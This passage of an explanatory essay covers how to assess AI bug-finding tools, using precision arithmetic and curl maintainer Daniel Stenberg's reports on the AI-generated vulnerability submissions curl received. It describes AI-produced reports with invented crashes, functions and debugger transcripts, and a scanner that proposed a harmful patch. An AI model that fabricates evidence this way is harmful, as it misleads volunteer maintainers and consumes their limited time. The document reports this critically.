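Suppose there are 1,000 weak catches and 20 of them are real bugs. Three imaginary judges would do as follows:

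| Judge | Catches discarded | False alarms among them | Precision | Bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything a false alarm | 1,000 | 980 | 98% | 20 |
| Discards 700 at random | 700 | 686 | 98% | 14 |
| Discards 700 and never makes a mistake | 700 | 700 | 100% | 0 |

Discarding 70% of the catches at random achieves the same 98% precision and the same saving, but loses most of the bugs. The important measure is how many real bugs are among the discarded catches. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a judge could get a high precision by calling every catch false. They consider the 70% saving the important result and believe that they lost no real bugs. But 70% of the 600 catches is 420, and a precision of just over 98% would allow up to eight real bugs among them. With the 70% saving, the same reviewers can handle 3.3 times as many catches, somewhat less than the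 factor of about four given in the paper.

When real bugs are rare, a judge's bug reports are also hard to trust. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of real bugs and 90% of false alarms. Among the 1,000 catches, it would flag 18 of the 20 real bugs and 98 of the 980 false alarms as bugs, so only 16% of the catches it flagged would be real bugs. If 500 of the 1,000 catches were real bugs, that share would be 90%. A model's accuracy on a balanced set of test failures is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a stream of mostly correct code.

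### What a false report costs a volunteer

At Meta, the person who receives the question has just written the code. Bug reports to an open-source project often come from strangers, and the maintainers have to work out whether anything in them is true. In the experiment by Maaz and colleagues, expert review took about an hour per bug. The burden of reviewing reports is especially well documented for curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on his blog for years.

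In December 2023, a user reported a memory error in curl's code for WebSockets, a kind of network connection. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. According to daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error. He asked the reporter for details, received more made-up claims and closed the report that afternoon. Other reports were more elaborate. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October 2026, analyzes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugger output were all made up. A maintainer can't rely on a convincing debugger transcript without reproducing the crash on their own machine. FuzzAgent makes this kind of check before it reports anything.

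By July 2025, about 20% of the submissions were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), each report took three or four members of the security team between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and some members had only three hours a week for curl. Confident but invented reports take up this time because the team can't skip a claim that, if true, could put billions of devices at risk.

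The project had paid more than $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. It ended this *bug bounty* on 31 January 2026, mainly to remove the incentive to report made-up vulnerabilities. It also moved vulnerability reporting from HackerOne, a platform built for that purpose, to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March without offering rewards.

### From invented bugs to unimportant ones

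Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although every report in recent months involved AI to some extent. Many reports now include a working demonstration of the problem. The end of the bounty may have helped, but models also improved, and the curl figures can't separate the two effects. Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports in 2025.

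The share of reports that describe a real problem has risen sharply:

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| The first 415, up to about the end of 2023 | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 | under 5% | – |
| 2026 | 15–16% by April | about 43% on average |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 80% |

The last row comes from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that sign up. On 5 November 2026, it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

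So 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, but the scanner was wrong about the importance of most of them. The project had also recently raised its threshold for a vulnerability, which lowers the share of findings confirmed as vulnerabilities. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had similar results. According to daniel.haxx.se, its May 2026 report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

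A demonstration proves that curl does something unexpected, but not that the problem could hurt anyone. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that models find strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Reporters often don't know enough about how people use the library to judge whether such a combination matters. He adds that human reporters are also poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

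Better reports have not reduced the work of reviewing them. A real bug with uncertain consequences can take hours or days to assess, whereas one search can show that a reported function doesn't exist. In spring 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In an informal poll for daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), developers from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest.

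Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has required people to report problems of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Only more serious problems stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that each new report first gets a label marking it as awaiting assessment. The maintainers then give it a severity or decide that it is just a bug, and they will reconsider if someone makes a convincing case. Curl's disclosure policy also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text.
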